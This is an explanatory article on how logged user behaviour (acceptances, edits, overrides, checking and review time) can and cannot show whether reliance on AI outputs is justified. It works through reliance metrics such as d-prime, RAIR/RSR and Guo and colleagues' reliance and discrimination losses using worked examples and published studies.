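# How user behaviour shows whether trust in AI outputs is justified: acceptance, edits, overrides and review time

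## Trust, reliance and what a user's action can show

People who work with AI systems may send a drafted reply unchanged, correct a figure in it, discard it, or look something up before deciding. Software records many of these actions, and organisations often read the records as a sign of trust. The question of whether such trust is justified is older than present-day AI. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the 1980s, when researchers found that people followed computerised decision aids even when the advice was plainly wrong, and that operators in other settings ignored control systems they should have heeded.

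Suppose an AI system drafts replies for a customer service team, and employees either send each draft or discard it and write a new one. Ines and Paul each get 100 drafts in a week and send 95. Ines skims all of hers and compares any refund amount that looks doubtful with the order system. She finds five wrong amounts and writes those replies herself. Paul does not read his drafts. He discards five because they are for regular customers he likes to write to personally. A log that stores one click per draft records 95 sent and five discarded for both of them. It does not capture the difference between them because Ines did her checking in another program and Paul's failure to read produced no click.

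### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Most researchers in this field take their definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of work on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Researchers cannot observe an attitude directly, but they can observe reliance, which is the act of using an AI output in one's own decision or work.

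Lee and See place trust and reliance on a chain taken from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. Often they don't. An operator may trust a machine but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on, or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Reliance without much trust is just as common. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists some motives for it, including saving time, reducing workload and exploring what a system can do.

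Both gaps appear among the students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026). They called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway because nobody else was available at two in the morning. They also thought their instructors had real expertise, but often avoided asking them for fear of being judged.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation. Differences in the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in following. Reliance therefore gives some information about trust, but an employer who uses it to infer how much a particular person trusts the AI will often be wrong.

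Checking is even harder to interpret. In the same experiment, people who made more use of the underlying evidence reported lower trust, and one of them explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Yet Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users and found no detectable link between trust and checking (a correlation of 0.01). About 67% said they double-check before acting, while only 37% said they generally trust the answers. Pyae asked one question about each, and most respondents were young students in technical subjects, so the survey rules out a strong link in that group but not a weak one. Some people check because they doubt the system, and others because they always check. Chat transcripts aren't enough to tell which reason applies. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they contain what users say next but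 leave out most of what users believe and later decide.

### When trust is justified

Justified trust is reliance that fits the user's evidence about the system, given the stakes and the effort needed to check its outputs. It must also be reliance that would fall if the system got worse. Although "trust" suggests an attitude, this definition applies to behaviour, because that is what other people can examine. Mehrotra and colleagues found no single definition of appropriate trust in the field, and much confusion between it and appropriate reliance.

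*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) calls trust warranted when the system's actual ability to do the job causes it. Its counterexample is a user who trusts a model because the interface looks polished. Good interfaces and good models often go together, since both cost money, but this user's trust would not change if someone made the model worse and left the interface alone. The paper therefore proposes testing whether trust is warranted by measuring it, making the system better or worse, and measuring it again.

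The test distinguishes Ines's reliance from Paul's. If an update doubled the number of wrong refund amounts, Ines would start discarding more drafts, while Paul would still send 95. Paul's trust would be unwarranted even if every draft had been correct and his habit had done no damage.

A person who relies on a system because of its good track record cannot react to a decline before some sign of it reaches them, so their reliance may fall late without anyone being at fault. They can still be expected to stay open to such signs. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), a philosophical treatment of when people may defer to AI, sets out roughly this condition. It treats an output as one reason among others, and requires users to keep reassessing the system's reliability and to recognise facts that undercut it in the case at hand.

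### Four outcomes of a review

Once we know whether an output was right, each decision to accept or override it falls into one of four groups. Suppose six of Ines's 100 drafts and six of Paul's contained an error, and Ines missed one of hers. The table compares their weeks with a real experiment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Each person saw 16 listings with advice from an AI system, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right on exactly 75%.

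| Outcome | Ines | Paul | Mishra and colleagues, share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right output accepted | 94 | 89 | 54.2% |
| Right output overridden | 0 | 5 | 20.8% |
| Wrong output accepted | 1 | 6 | 15.3% |
| Wrong output overridden | 5 | 0 | 9.7% |

The acceptance rate adds the first and third rows together, so it is 95 for both employees. The override rate also doesn't distinguish between rejecting good advice and rejecting bad advice. Participants in the car experiment overrode the AI in 30.5% of their decisions, and about two in three of those overrides rejected good advice.

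*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that any share of accepted advice is compatible with a range of final accuracy, and that the range is widest when the share equals the AI's own accuracy. If an AI system gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and a person accepts 90 of its answers and overrides the other ten, final accuracy can range from 80%, when all ten overrides replace correct answers, to 100%, when they replace the ten errors. The formulas that separate how often people accept advice from how well they choose start from the numbers of correct and incorrect answers that people accept and override.

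The top row is also uncertain evidence of reliance. Ines may have accepted a draft that matched, word for word, what she was about to write, in which case it is doubtful that she relied on the AI at all. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) leaves such cases out of its reliance measures. Researchers can identify them by collecting the person's own answer before showing the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which did this. Workplaces rarely record a first answer, so an acceptance in a work log may mean only that the person already agreed with the AI.

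### Grading by outcome and by strategy

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) favour strategy-graded reliance, which counts acceptance as appropriate when the AI should be expected to do better than the person, and rejection as appropriate otherwise. They consider outcome-graded reliance a poor standard. It judges the four outcomes by whether the output was right, so accepting a wrong output is overreliance and overriding a right one is underreliance.

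Judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the user's strategy can lead to different conclusions about the same decision. Suppose a bookkeeper sorts invoices into two tax categories with an AI suggestion on the screen. Past audits show that on domestic invoices the AI is right 98 times in 100 and she, working alone, 90 times. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 11.6 invoices in every 100, and the AI will be right on 9.8 of those, or about 84%. They disagree on a domestic invoice that has nothing odd about it, and the supplier, who could settle the matter, can't be reached until after the filing deadline. She takes the AI's category, and it later proves wrong. She overrelied if judged by the outcome, but her strategy was right, because habitually choosing her own category in such cases would lead to far more errors.

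Suppose she now gets a foreign invoice, a kind on which she knows the AI is right only 60 times in 100 while she is right 90 times. She accepts the AI's suggestion without checking it, against her own first impression, and it happens to be correct. Her decision is acceptable under the outcome standard but counts as overreliance under the strategy standard, which seems to match what her manager would think on hearing how she made it.

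Fok and Weld raise two objections to grading reliance by outcome. The grade depends on luck and can't be known until the result is in; a patient who saw the best doctor did not choose badly because the treatment failed. Identical decisions can also get different grades. Two loan applications may have the same features and get the same AI recommendation, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults. Fok and Weld also use an example to show that a perfect outcome grade is a poor guide to the quality of the work. Avery classifies images correctly 80% of the time and Blake 50%, and both can always tell when an AI that is right 10% of the time has classified an image correctly. Each accepts all the correct suggestions and no others, and classifies the remaining images alone. Both have perfect records of reliance, but Avery's final accuracy is 82% and Blake's is 55%.

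Fok and Weld acknowledge that the strategy standard also has a weakness, because it leaves open what information the expectation should be based on. It could be based on past accuracy alone, which might justify Paul's behaviour. If the drafts are right 94 times in 100 and his own replies only 90, sending every draft unread is the better choice. But a policy of that kind can never make person and AI together better than the AI alone, and it ignores the refund amounts in front of him. The expectation could instead take account of the details of the case, which demands more of the user. Experienced photographers, for example, leave the camera's automatic exposure on most of the time and override it in snow, where they know it errs. The expectation could also depend on the kind of answer. For instance, a user might accept positive results from a cautious system and check only the negative ones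 closely.

Justified trust is close to Fok and Weld's strategy-based rule, which compares the expected performance of the person and the AI, but it also depends on how serious an error would be and how much effort a check would take. A user who can look something up can check the output as well as accept or reject it.

Outcomes are still important. A customer who receives the wrong refund isn't helped by the fact that Paul's policy was defensible on average. Luck largely evens out over several hundred decisions, and anyone with an answer key can count the correct ones, whereas few workplaces know how accurate their staff would be without the AI. Raees and Papangelis found that 16 of their 22 experiments reported the accuracy of final decisions.

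Even in aggregate, though, outcome grades can mislead about the cause of a problem. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a contradiction in earlier experiments. People with AI advice often did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed the advice more. Yet under the outcome definition, most of the lost performance came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests the opposite. The paper resolves this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and by separating how often people side with the AI when they disagree with it from how well they choose when to do so.

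Judging reliance by its outcomes suits questions about a process, such as how many errors reach customers, whether reviewers catch anything, or which of two review screens works better. Judging the user's strategy is more suitable for a single decision, as in an incident review or a complaint against an employee. It also suits writing rules for staff, who have to apply them before anyone knows the right answer.

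Some recommendations, such as which of two job candidates to prefer, can't be checked against a right answer. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) tests how well a language model's recommendations hold up in such cases. Its tests repeat the prompt, reorder or reword the options, add detail to the situation, and finally move to broader or related situations. A recommendation that changes when the prompt is merely repeated or the options are reworded gets no warrant, and one that stays the same throughout gets strong warrant. Across seven models, stronger warrant was associated with more agreement among independent people, and the association was significant for six. A stable recommendation can still be wrong, but the tests give a user something to base an expectation on.

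### The behaviours a log can hold

Accept-or-reject records suit a system that gives one answer at a time. They fit written text less well, because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, a user may keep the direction of a passage and doubt its facts. They recommend looking at edits, at checking and at what finally came of the work. Five behaviours matter most for judging reliance:

- Acceptance is the taking of an output, with or without edits, and it shows use, whatever the reason for it.
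- An edit is a change to an output that the user keeps, and it may remove an error, miss one or add one.
- An override is a decision to reject an output or replace it, which may reflect a fault in the output or, as with Paul's regular customers, a preference that has nothing to do with quality.
- Verification is checking an output against something else, such as a source, a test or one's own calculation, and it often happens outside the program that keeps the log.
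- Review time is the interval between the output's appearance and the user's action, and it limits how much reading can have taken place without proving that any did.

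## Measuring whether acceptance follows correctness

Suppose an AI system labels 1,000 customer messages as urgent or not urgent and gets 900 of them right. Two reviewers each check all 1,000 labels and either accept or switch each one. Reviewer A accepts 870 right labels and 30 wrong ones. Reviewer B accepts 810 right labels and 90 wrong ones. Both accept 900 labels in total, so both have an acceptance rate of 90%.

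A's catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer rejects or corrects, is 70%, and B's is 10%. B accepts 90% of both the right and the wrong labels, about what would happen if B rejected every tenth label without reading it. After the review, 94% of A's labels are right, compared with 82% of B's. The company would have done better to use the AI's labels unchanged than to have B review them.

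### d-prime

A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error, so a high catch rate doesn't prove much by itself. Measuring discrimination, the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, requires comparing how the same reviewer treats both. Researchers often do this with signal detection theory, a branch of psychology about how people tell a signal from background noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who have to spot inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

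The theory assumes that every output gives the reviewer some impression of how right it looks, which we can picture as a score. The scores of right outputs form one bell curve and the scores of wrong outputs form another of the same width. The reviewer accepts whatever scores above a threshold. The measure called d-prime (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves, counted in standard deviations:

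d′ = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A accepts 96.7% of the right labels, so the centre of the curve for right labels lies 1.83 standard deviations above A's threshold. A accepts 30% of the wrong labels, so the centre of their curve lies 0.52 below it. The distance between the two centres, d-prime, is therefore about 2.4. B accepts 90% of both kinds, so the two z values are equal and d-prime is 0, which means that B's acceptance doesn't distinguish right labels from wrong ones.

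A companion measure, c, is the position of the threshold. It equals minus one half of the sum of the same two z values. It is zero when the threshold lies midway between the curves and negative when the reviewer leans towards accepting. A and B have the same acceptance rate, but A's c is −0.65 and B's is −1.28, so c can't be calculated from the acceptance rate alone.

The formula gives no finite value when a reviewer accepts all or none of one kind of output, because z is then infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used it when measuring whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones. With this correction, Ines, who checked doubtful refunds and missed one of six wrong drafts, has a d-prime of 3.35, and Paul, who sent drafts unread, has a d-prime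 of 0.1. Hers would have been 2.9 if she had missed two wrong drafts instead of one, so the exact value means little with only six errors in the sample.

Comparing d-prime across studies also requires checking what the signal was. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Their d-prime measures how well people told present themes from absent ones, not how well they told right AI outputs from wrong ones. Recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time had no significant effect on d-prime or accuracy, but they lowered the amount of evidence people needed to say a theme was present. The threshold c was 0.19 lower than in a group without AI, and 0.34 lower when an explanation came with the recommendation. In a search for suspects, such a shift would mean more false accusations even if overall accuracy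 stayed the same.

### What the reviewers would have answered alone

Many of the 870 correct labels that A accepted are ones A would have chosen without help. Suppose the software had asked each reviewer for their own label before showing the AI's. The table gives one set of counts that fits the totals above, and the names that three schools of research use for each combination. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 experiments followed what they call the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view.

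| First answer | AI | Final answer | A | B | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 80 | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | 0 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 30 | 90 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
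| Wrong | Right | Right | 90 | 90 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 70 | 10 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | 0 | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 780 | 720 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

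The traditional view is based on the outcome, regardless of the person's first answer. The appropriateness view, from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), includes only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. The dominance view, which Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023, is based on whether the AI's influence on the person did good or harm.

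The views differ on mistakes that the reviewer and the AI share. On the traditional count, A overrelied 30 times and B 90 times. On the appropriateness count, each overrelied ten times, because A would have chosen the other 20 wrong labels anyway, and B the other 80. Schemmer and colleagues defend leaving these out by arguing that misleading someone who had the right answer is ethically different from confirming a mistake the person would have made alone. That is a good reason when measuring how the advice affected the person, but a poor one for a company that pays reviewers to find errors, since shared mistakes reach the customer too.

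The names can mislead. Under the dominance view, "over-reliance" includes switching from a wrong answer to a right one, which is a success under the other two views.

### The measures in common use

Each measure in the table below is calculated from the counts above. The last column shows how many of the 22 experiments used that measure, according to Raees and Papangelis. "Disagreements" are cases where the reviewer's first answer differed from the AI's, and both reviewers had 200 of them.

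| Measure | Formula | A | B | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right final answers ÷ all decisions | 94% | 82% | 16 |
| Agreement fraction | Final answers matching the AI ÷ all decisions | 90% | 90% | 8 |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ disagreements | 50% | 50% | 8 |
| Overreliance rate | Wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs | 30% | 90% | 13 |
| Underreliance rate | Right outputs overridden ÷ all right outputs | 3.3% | 10% | 8 |
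| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to a right AI answer ÷ cases with a wrong first answer and a right AI answer | 75% | 50% | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right first answers kept ÷ cases with a right first answer and a wrong AI answer | 87.5% | 50% | 9 |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | Right final answers after a disagreement ÷ disagreements | 80% | 50% | 5 |

The agreement fraction is another name for the acceptance rate, and it can't distinguish A from B. Neither can the switch fraction, even though it excludes cases in which the AI confirmed the reviewer's first answer. Each reviewer switched to the AI's answer in 100 of 200 disagreements. When the AI was right, A switched in 90 of 120 disagreements and B in 90 of 180.

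Overreliance and underreliance rates do take correctness into account, but they have to be read together, because someone who overrides every output has an overreliance rate of zero. The formulas also vary from paper to paper. Raees and Papangelis define overreliance as the number of correct first answers that users gave up for a wrong AI answer, divided by the total number of disagreements. This gives 5% for both A and B, whereas the formula in the table gives 30% for A and 90% for B. A published overreliance rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its denominator.

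Accuracy with initial disagreement depends on both the user's judgement and how often the AI is right when the two disagree. B would have scored 90% by switching to the AI's answer every time, and A would have scored 60%.

Schemmer and colleagues measure two skills separately. RAIR covers cases in which the user was initially wrong and the AI could help, and RSR covers cases in which the user was initially right and the AI could do harm. Both formulas depend on whether the user's first answer was right, so neither can be calculated from final answers alone. The user must also give that first answer before seeing the AI's, because an answer given afterwards may already reflect the advice. A user who had adopted the AI's view would then appear to have held it from the start.

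*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who answer before seeing the AI's answer may cling to their own. The paper reanalyses an image-labelling experiment by Tejeda and colleagues, in which people who answered first accepted less advice and ended up less accurate than people who saw the AI's answer straight away.

RAIR and RSR also leave out many cases. Of B's 100 wrong labels, 80 were shared mistakes, so B's RSR of 50% is calculated from the other 20 and doesn't show that B caught only 10 of the 100 errors.

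A person who switches at random in 30% of disagreements will have an RAIR of about 30% and an RSR of about 70%. The 70% reflects only a reluctance to switch, not skill at resisting bad advice. The two figures show an ability to tell good advice from bad only if they add up to more than 100%.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and analysed the answers of 199. Each person judged 16 reviews before and after seeing an AI's advice, which was right for half of them. Without explanations, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its prediction, RAIR rose to 38.9% (p = 0.05), while RSR did not change significantly (69.5%).

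People who saw no explanations switched to the AI's answer in 29.6% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, and in 28.1% of the cases where it was wrong and they were right. Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but this group mostly kept their first answer whether the AI was right or wrong. With explanations, the gap between the two switching rates widened from about 1.5 to 8.3 percentage points. That gap is still modest, but it is better evidence than either RSR figure that people could tell right advice from wrong.

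People showed a similar reluctance in a much larger set of data. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on skin cancer, deepfake videos, news headlines and other subjects. When people and the AI disagreed, people adopted correct advice 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. For these disagreements, the averages correspond to a d-prime of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, which means people leaned towards rejecting advice. People were right in about 52% of the disagreements and the AI in roughly 62%, so people would have done better on those cases by always accepting its advice.

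### Guo and colleagues' framework

People can score low on disagreements because they switch too often, too seldom, or in the wrong cases. To separate these causes, Guo and colleagues use an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how often each side is right in cases of that kind, and then picks one of the answers.

In the invoice example, the bookkeeper sorts 90% of both domestic and foreign invoices correctly, while the AI is right on 98% of domestic and 60% of foreign ones. If she gets 500 domestic and 100 foreign invoices, and her mistakes are independent of the AI's, they disagree on 58 domestic invoices, where the AI is right on 49, and on 42 foreign ones, where it is right on six. Both are right from the start on 495 invoices, and both are wrong on five.

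1. The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the person ends up with the AI's answer. It has the same formula as the switch fraction. Suppose hers is 79%.
2. The rational baseline is the better of two blanket policies, always following the AI or always following the person. The AI alone gets 550 invoices right and she alone gets 540, so the baseline is 550.
3. The rational benchmark is what the ideal decision-maker would score. It would follow the AI on domestic disagreements and the bookkeeper on foreign ones, for 495 + 49 + 36 = 580 right. Its reliance level of 58% is the appropriate one. The difference of 30 invoices between benchmark and baseline is the most that combining the two could add.
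4. Next comes the score of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI as often as she does. It ranks the disagreements by how much likelier the AI is to be right than the person, and accepts from the top until it reaches 79%. That takes in all 58 domestic disagreements and 21 foreign ones, for a total of 565.
5. Reliance loss is the gap between 580 and 565, divided by the 30 invoices at stake, which gives 0.5. It is the cost of accepting too often.
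6. Discrimination loss is the gap between 565 and her real score, again divided by 30. If she got 555 right, it is 0.33. It is the cost of accepting on the wrong invoices.

She did better than either blanket policy but gained only five of the 30 invoices she could have. Telling her to accept the AI's outputs less often could gain at most 15 more. To gain the other ten, she would have to notice that the AI is weak on foreign invoices.

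Guo and colleagues measure losses in points scored instead of distance from the right reliance level, because that distance can exaggerate a problem. If the person and the AI are both guessing, every reliance level gives the same result, so there is nothing to correct.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three well-known experiments this way. In Lai and Tan's 2019 study, people looked for fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was far better at the task than they were. Simply following the AI beat the participants' decisions in almost every comparison, and the benchmark was only slightly above that baseline. The human answers could add little to the AI's, so the design was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI together can beat either alone. Telling participants how accurate the AI was led to a smaller discrimination loss than highlighting words in the review, with about the same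 reliance loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that knowing the accuracy helped people pick out the cases where the AI was better. This explanation is a guess, and it is puzzling because the same accuracy figure applied to every review.

The second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), used questions from the American law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People using the AI did better than people or the AI alone. They also relied on it more than they should have, which Bansal and colleagues suggested as a reason why explanations brought no improvement. The reanalysis found that this over-reliance reduced their performance very little, so training them to trust the AI a bit less would have helped little. Most of the loss came from choosing the wrong questions on which to accept the AI's answer. Explanations made no significant difference to either source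 of loss.

In the third study, Fogliato and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, and others made their own prediction first. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo and colleagues found that people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought people closer to the right amount of reliance without making them better at choosing when to rely on the AI.

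The benchmark is the weak point of these results. Each hotel review is unique, so researchers can't observe how often the AI is right on that exact text. The main analysis assumed the ideal decision-maker could foresee each case's outcome, which sets the benchmark too high and can make human discrimination look worse than it was. A second analysis grouped similar cases to get a more cautious benchmark, and Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held. The framework also requires people to choose between the two answers, so it doesn't suit estimates that they can average. A large discrimination loss doesn't show whether a person misjudged the AI or themselves.

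### How accuracy can rise without better judgement

If a new explanation feature makes reviewers more accurate, it is tempting to conclude that it helps them spot errors. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that this doesn't follow. They consider yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right more than half the time, and a reviewer who can't tell right outputs from wrong ones. If p is the AI's accuracy and a is the share of outputs the reviewer accepts, the expected result is

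final accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1) × a

The first term, p × a, counts right outputs that the reviewer happens to accept, and the second counts wrong outputs that the reviewer happens to override. Since p is above one half, accuracy rises linearly with acceptance. For reviewer B, with p at 90%, each extra ten points of acceptance adds eight points of accuracy. B now accepts 90% and gets 82% right. If a livelier interface led B to accept 95%, accuracy would rise to 86%, but d-prime would still be zero. At 100% acceptance, B's accuracy would equal the AI's own 90%.

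Accuracy can rise by the same amount whether acceptance rises or falls. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI that is right 70% of the time and reviewers who accept half its outputs at random, so that half their final answers are right. One explanation lowers acceptance to 30% and makes the reviewers accept only right outputs, which raises accuracy to 60%. Another raises acceptance to 90%, and the reviewers override only right outputs. Accuracy is again 60%, so a team that compared only accuracy would call the two explanations equally good.

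Sometimes a group of users would do better by accepting more AI advice. Berger and colleagues found that people judging hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone, against 87% for the AI, and that taking more advice would have helped them a good deal even though they were poor at telling good advice from bad. In a set of book reviews, where people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, AI advice would have been clearly more useful only if people had become much better at telling good advice from bad.

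Beating the AI is stronger evidence of judgement, because a reviewer who can't tell right outputs from wrong ones won't do it on average, though they can by luck in a small sample. If the AI is right on seven of ten outputs, a reviewer who accepts seven at random has an 18% chance of being more accurate than the AI. If it is right on 60 of 100 and the reviewer accepts 95 at random, the chance is about 31%. A reviewer must also accept enough outputs to beat the AI. When the AI is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who accepts less than 80% of its outputs can't beat it however good their judgement is, because more than half of their overrides must fall on right answers.

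Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a quality score, Q, which rates a reviewer's accuracy on a scale from 0, the worst possible at their acceptance rate, to 1, the best possible. For A and B that range runs from 80% to 100%, so A's 94% gives a Q of 0.7 and B's 82% gives 0.1. Q is easy to misread because guessing doesn't score zero. B gets 0.1 despite showing no ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, and a reviewer who accepted half the outputs at random would get 0.5.

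They recommend Q for comparing studies because, they say, the AI's accuracy doesn't influence it, but the score that random acceptance produces can depend on that accuracy. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues that they reanalysed, Q was 0.29 with static explanations and 0.22 with interactive ones, while random acceptance at the same rates would have given about 0.33. In another, by Schoeffer and two co-authors, Q was between 0.50 and 0.53, against roughly 0.43 for random acceptance. Relative to random acceptance, the scores show no sign that participants in the first experiment could tell correct AI outputs from incorrect ones, and suggest that those in the second could do so a little.

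### When the truth or the first answer is missing

Laboratory researchers choose tasks with known correct answers and can ask participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Outside the laboratory, the correct answer or the user's initial answer is often missing, and sometimes both are.

| What is known | Measures that can still be calculated |
|---|---|
| Neither the truth nor a first answer | Agreement fraction |
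| A first answer but not the truth | Agreement fraction, switch fraction and Guo and colleagues' reliance level |
| The truth but no first answer | Agreement fraction, accuracy, catch rate, overreliance and underreliance rates, d-prime over all outputs, and Q |
| The truth and a first answer | All of these, plus RAIR, RSR, accuracy with initial disagreement, and Guo and colleagues' losses |

Measuring whether users discriminate between right and wrong outputs requires knowing which outputs were right. The switch fraction shows that the AI changes people's minds, but it would be 50% for both A and B. An organisation with a limited budget therefore gains more from checking which outputs were right, even for a random sample of decisions, than from recording more clicks.

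If the truth is known and only the first answer is missing, three totals are enough for yes-or-no decisions: the acceptance rate, the AI's accuracy and the final accuracy. Their sum, minus 100% and then halved, is the share of decisions in which the reviewer accepted a correct output. For A, that is (90 + 90 + 94 − 100) ÷ 2 = 87%, or 870 of the 1,000 labels. Subtracting this share from each total gives the other three outcomes, and the catch rate and d-prime can then be calculated. The method fails when there are more than two possible answers, because a reviewer can then replace a wrong output with another wrong one.

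A separate group working without AI can partly stand in for the missing first answers. Berger and colleagues used this method for the datasets in which nobody had answered the same case twice. Suppose 40% of the unaided group disagree with the AI on a case, but only 25% of the group that saw its advice do. The advice removed 15 of a possible 40 percentage points of disagreement, so the estimated rate of adopting it is 37.5%. Calculating this separately for right and wrong advice gives estimates of RAIR and RSR for the group, though not for any one person. The method works only if the two groups are alike, which random assignment ensures and a comparison between two departments doesn't. Berger and colleagues also recorded a rate of zero for cases in which the whole unaided group already agreed with the AI. Those cases had no disagreement for the advice to change, so the zeros make people look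 more resistant to advice than they may be.

These measures are harder to apply to written text. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly tested them on classification tasks, and that generated outputs often have no fixed truth and can be worth more to some users than to others. A drafted reply may have the right refund amount and the wrong delivery date. Calculating a catch rate for such drafts requires deciding whether one wrong date makes the whole reply wrong or whether to score each factual statement separately. This choice can change the result. If both the amount and the date are wrong in every draft, a reviewer who corrects only the amount could have a catch rate of 50% when scored by statement and 0% when scored by draft.

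## What an acceptance rate measures

Without an answer key or people's first answers, an organisation can still calculate the acceptance rate, which is the sum of two parts:

acceptance rate = p × r + (1 − p) × w

Here p is again the AI's accuracy, and r and w are the shares of right and wrong outputs that people accept. For a perfect reviewer, r is 1 and w is 0, so the acceptance rate equals p. If the AI is right 97% of the time, a perfect reviewer accepts 97% of its outputs, and so does someone who rejects three in every hundred without reading any. The table shows four ways to accept 970 of 1,000 outputs.

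| Reviewer | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 970 of 970 | 0 of 30 | 100% |
| Rejects at random | 941 of 970 | 29 of 30 | 3% |
| Careful, but fussy about style | 968 of 990 | 2 of 10 | 80% |
| Lenient, with a weaker AI | 890 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 20% |

The acceptance rate is more useful when the AI's accuracy has been estimated, for example by checking a random sample of outputs. If the AI gets 100 of 1,000 outputs wrong and the reviewer rejects only 30, at least 70 errors were accepted, even if all 30 rejections were correct. When the acceptance rate is higher than the AI's accuracy, the difference is the minimum share of all outputs that were wrong but accepted. When the rate is at or below the accuracy, the comparison doesn't show whether any errors were accepted.

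A rising rate is also ambiguous, because any of the three quantities may have changed. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) from AI coding agents. The reviewers approved 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. They also wrote 22% fewer comments per review, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that they were inspecting the code less, though better code would also attract fewer comments. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which counts against a general improvement in the agents, although experience and date increase together for any one reviewer. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality, and they acknowledge that the rise would be rational if the agents had improved.

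### How counting changes the figure

The same behaviour can produce very different acceptance rates, depending on what is counted. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) tracked suggestions from GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Over four weeks, the software found an average of 13,085 moments per user when a suggestion might be suitable, and displayed 1,872 suggestions. The average user accepted 504. Ten minutes after acceptance, 382 of those were still in the file with less than about a third of their text changed, including 241 that were unchanged.

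| What counts as acceptance | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Possible moments | 3.9% |
| Accepted | Suggestions shown | 26.9% |
| Still mostly unchanged after ten minutes | Suggestions shown | 20.4% |
| Still fully unchanged after ten minutes | Suggestions shown | 12.9% |

None of these rates accounts for whether the programmer read the suggestion. If users read only half of what Copilot showed them, they accepted about 54% of what they read. Inattention lowers the acceptance rate for code suggestions, because a programmer who doesn't read a suggestion usually keeps typing, which counts as a rejection. It raises the rate for permission requests, because the agent waits for an answer and approving is the quickest way to let it continue.

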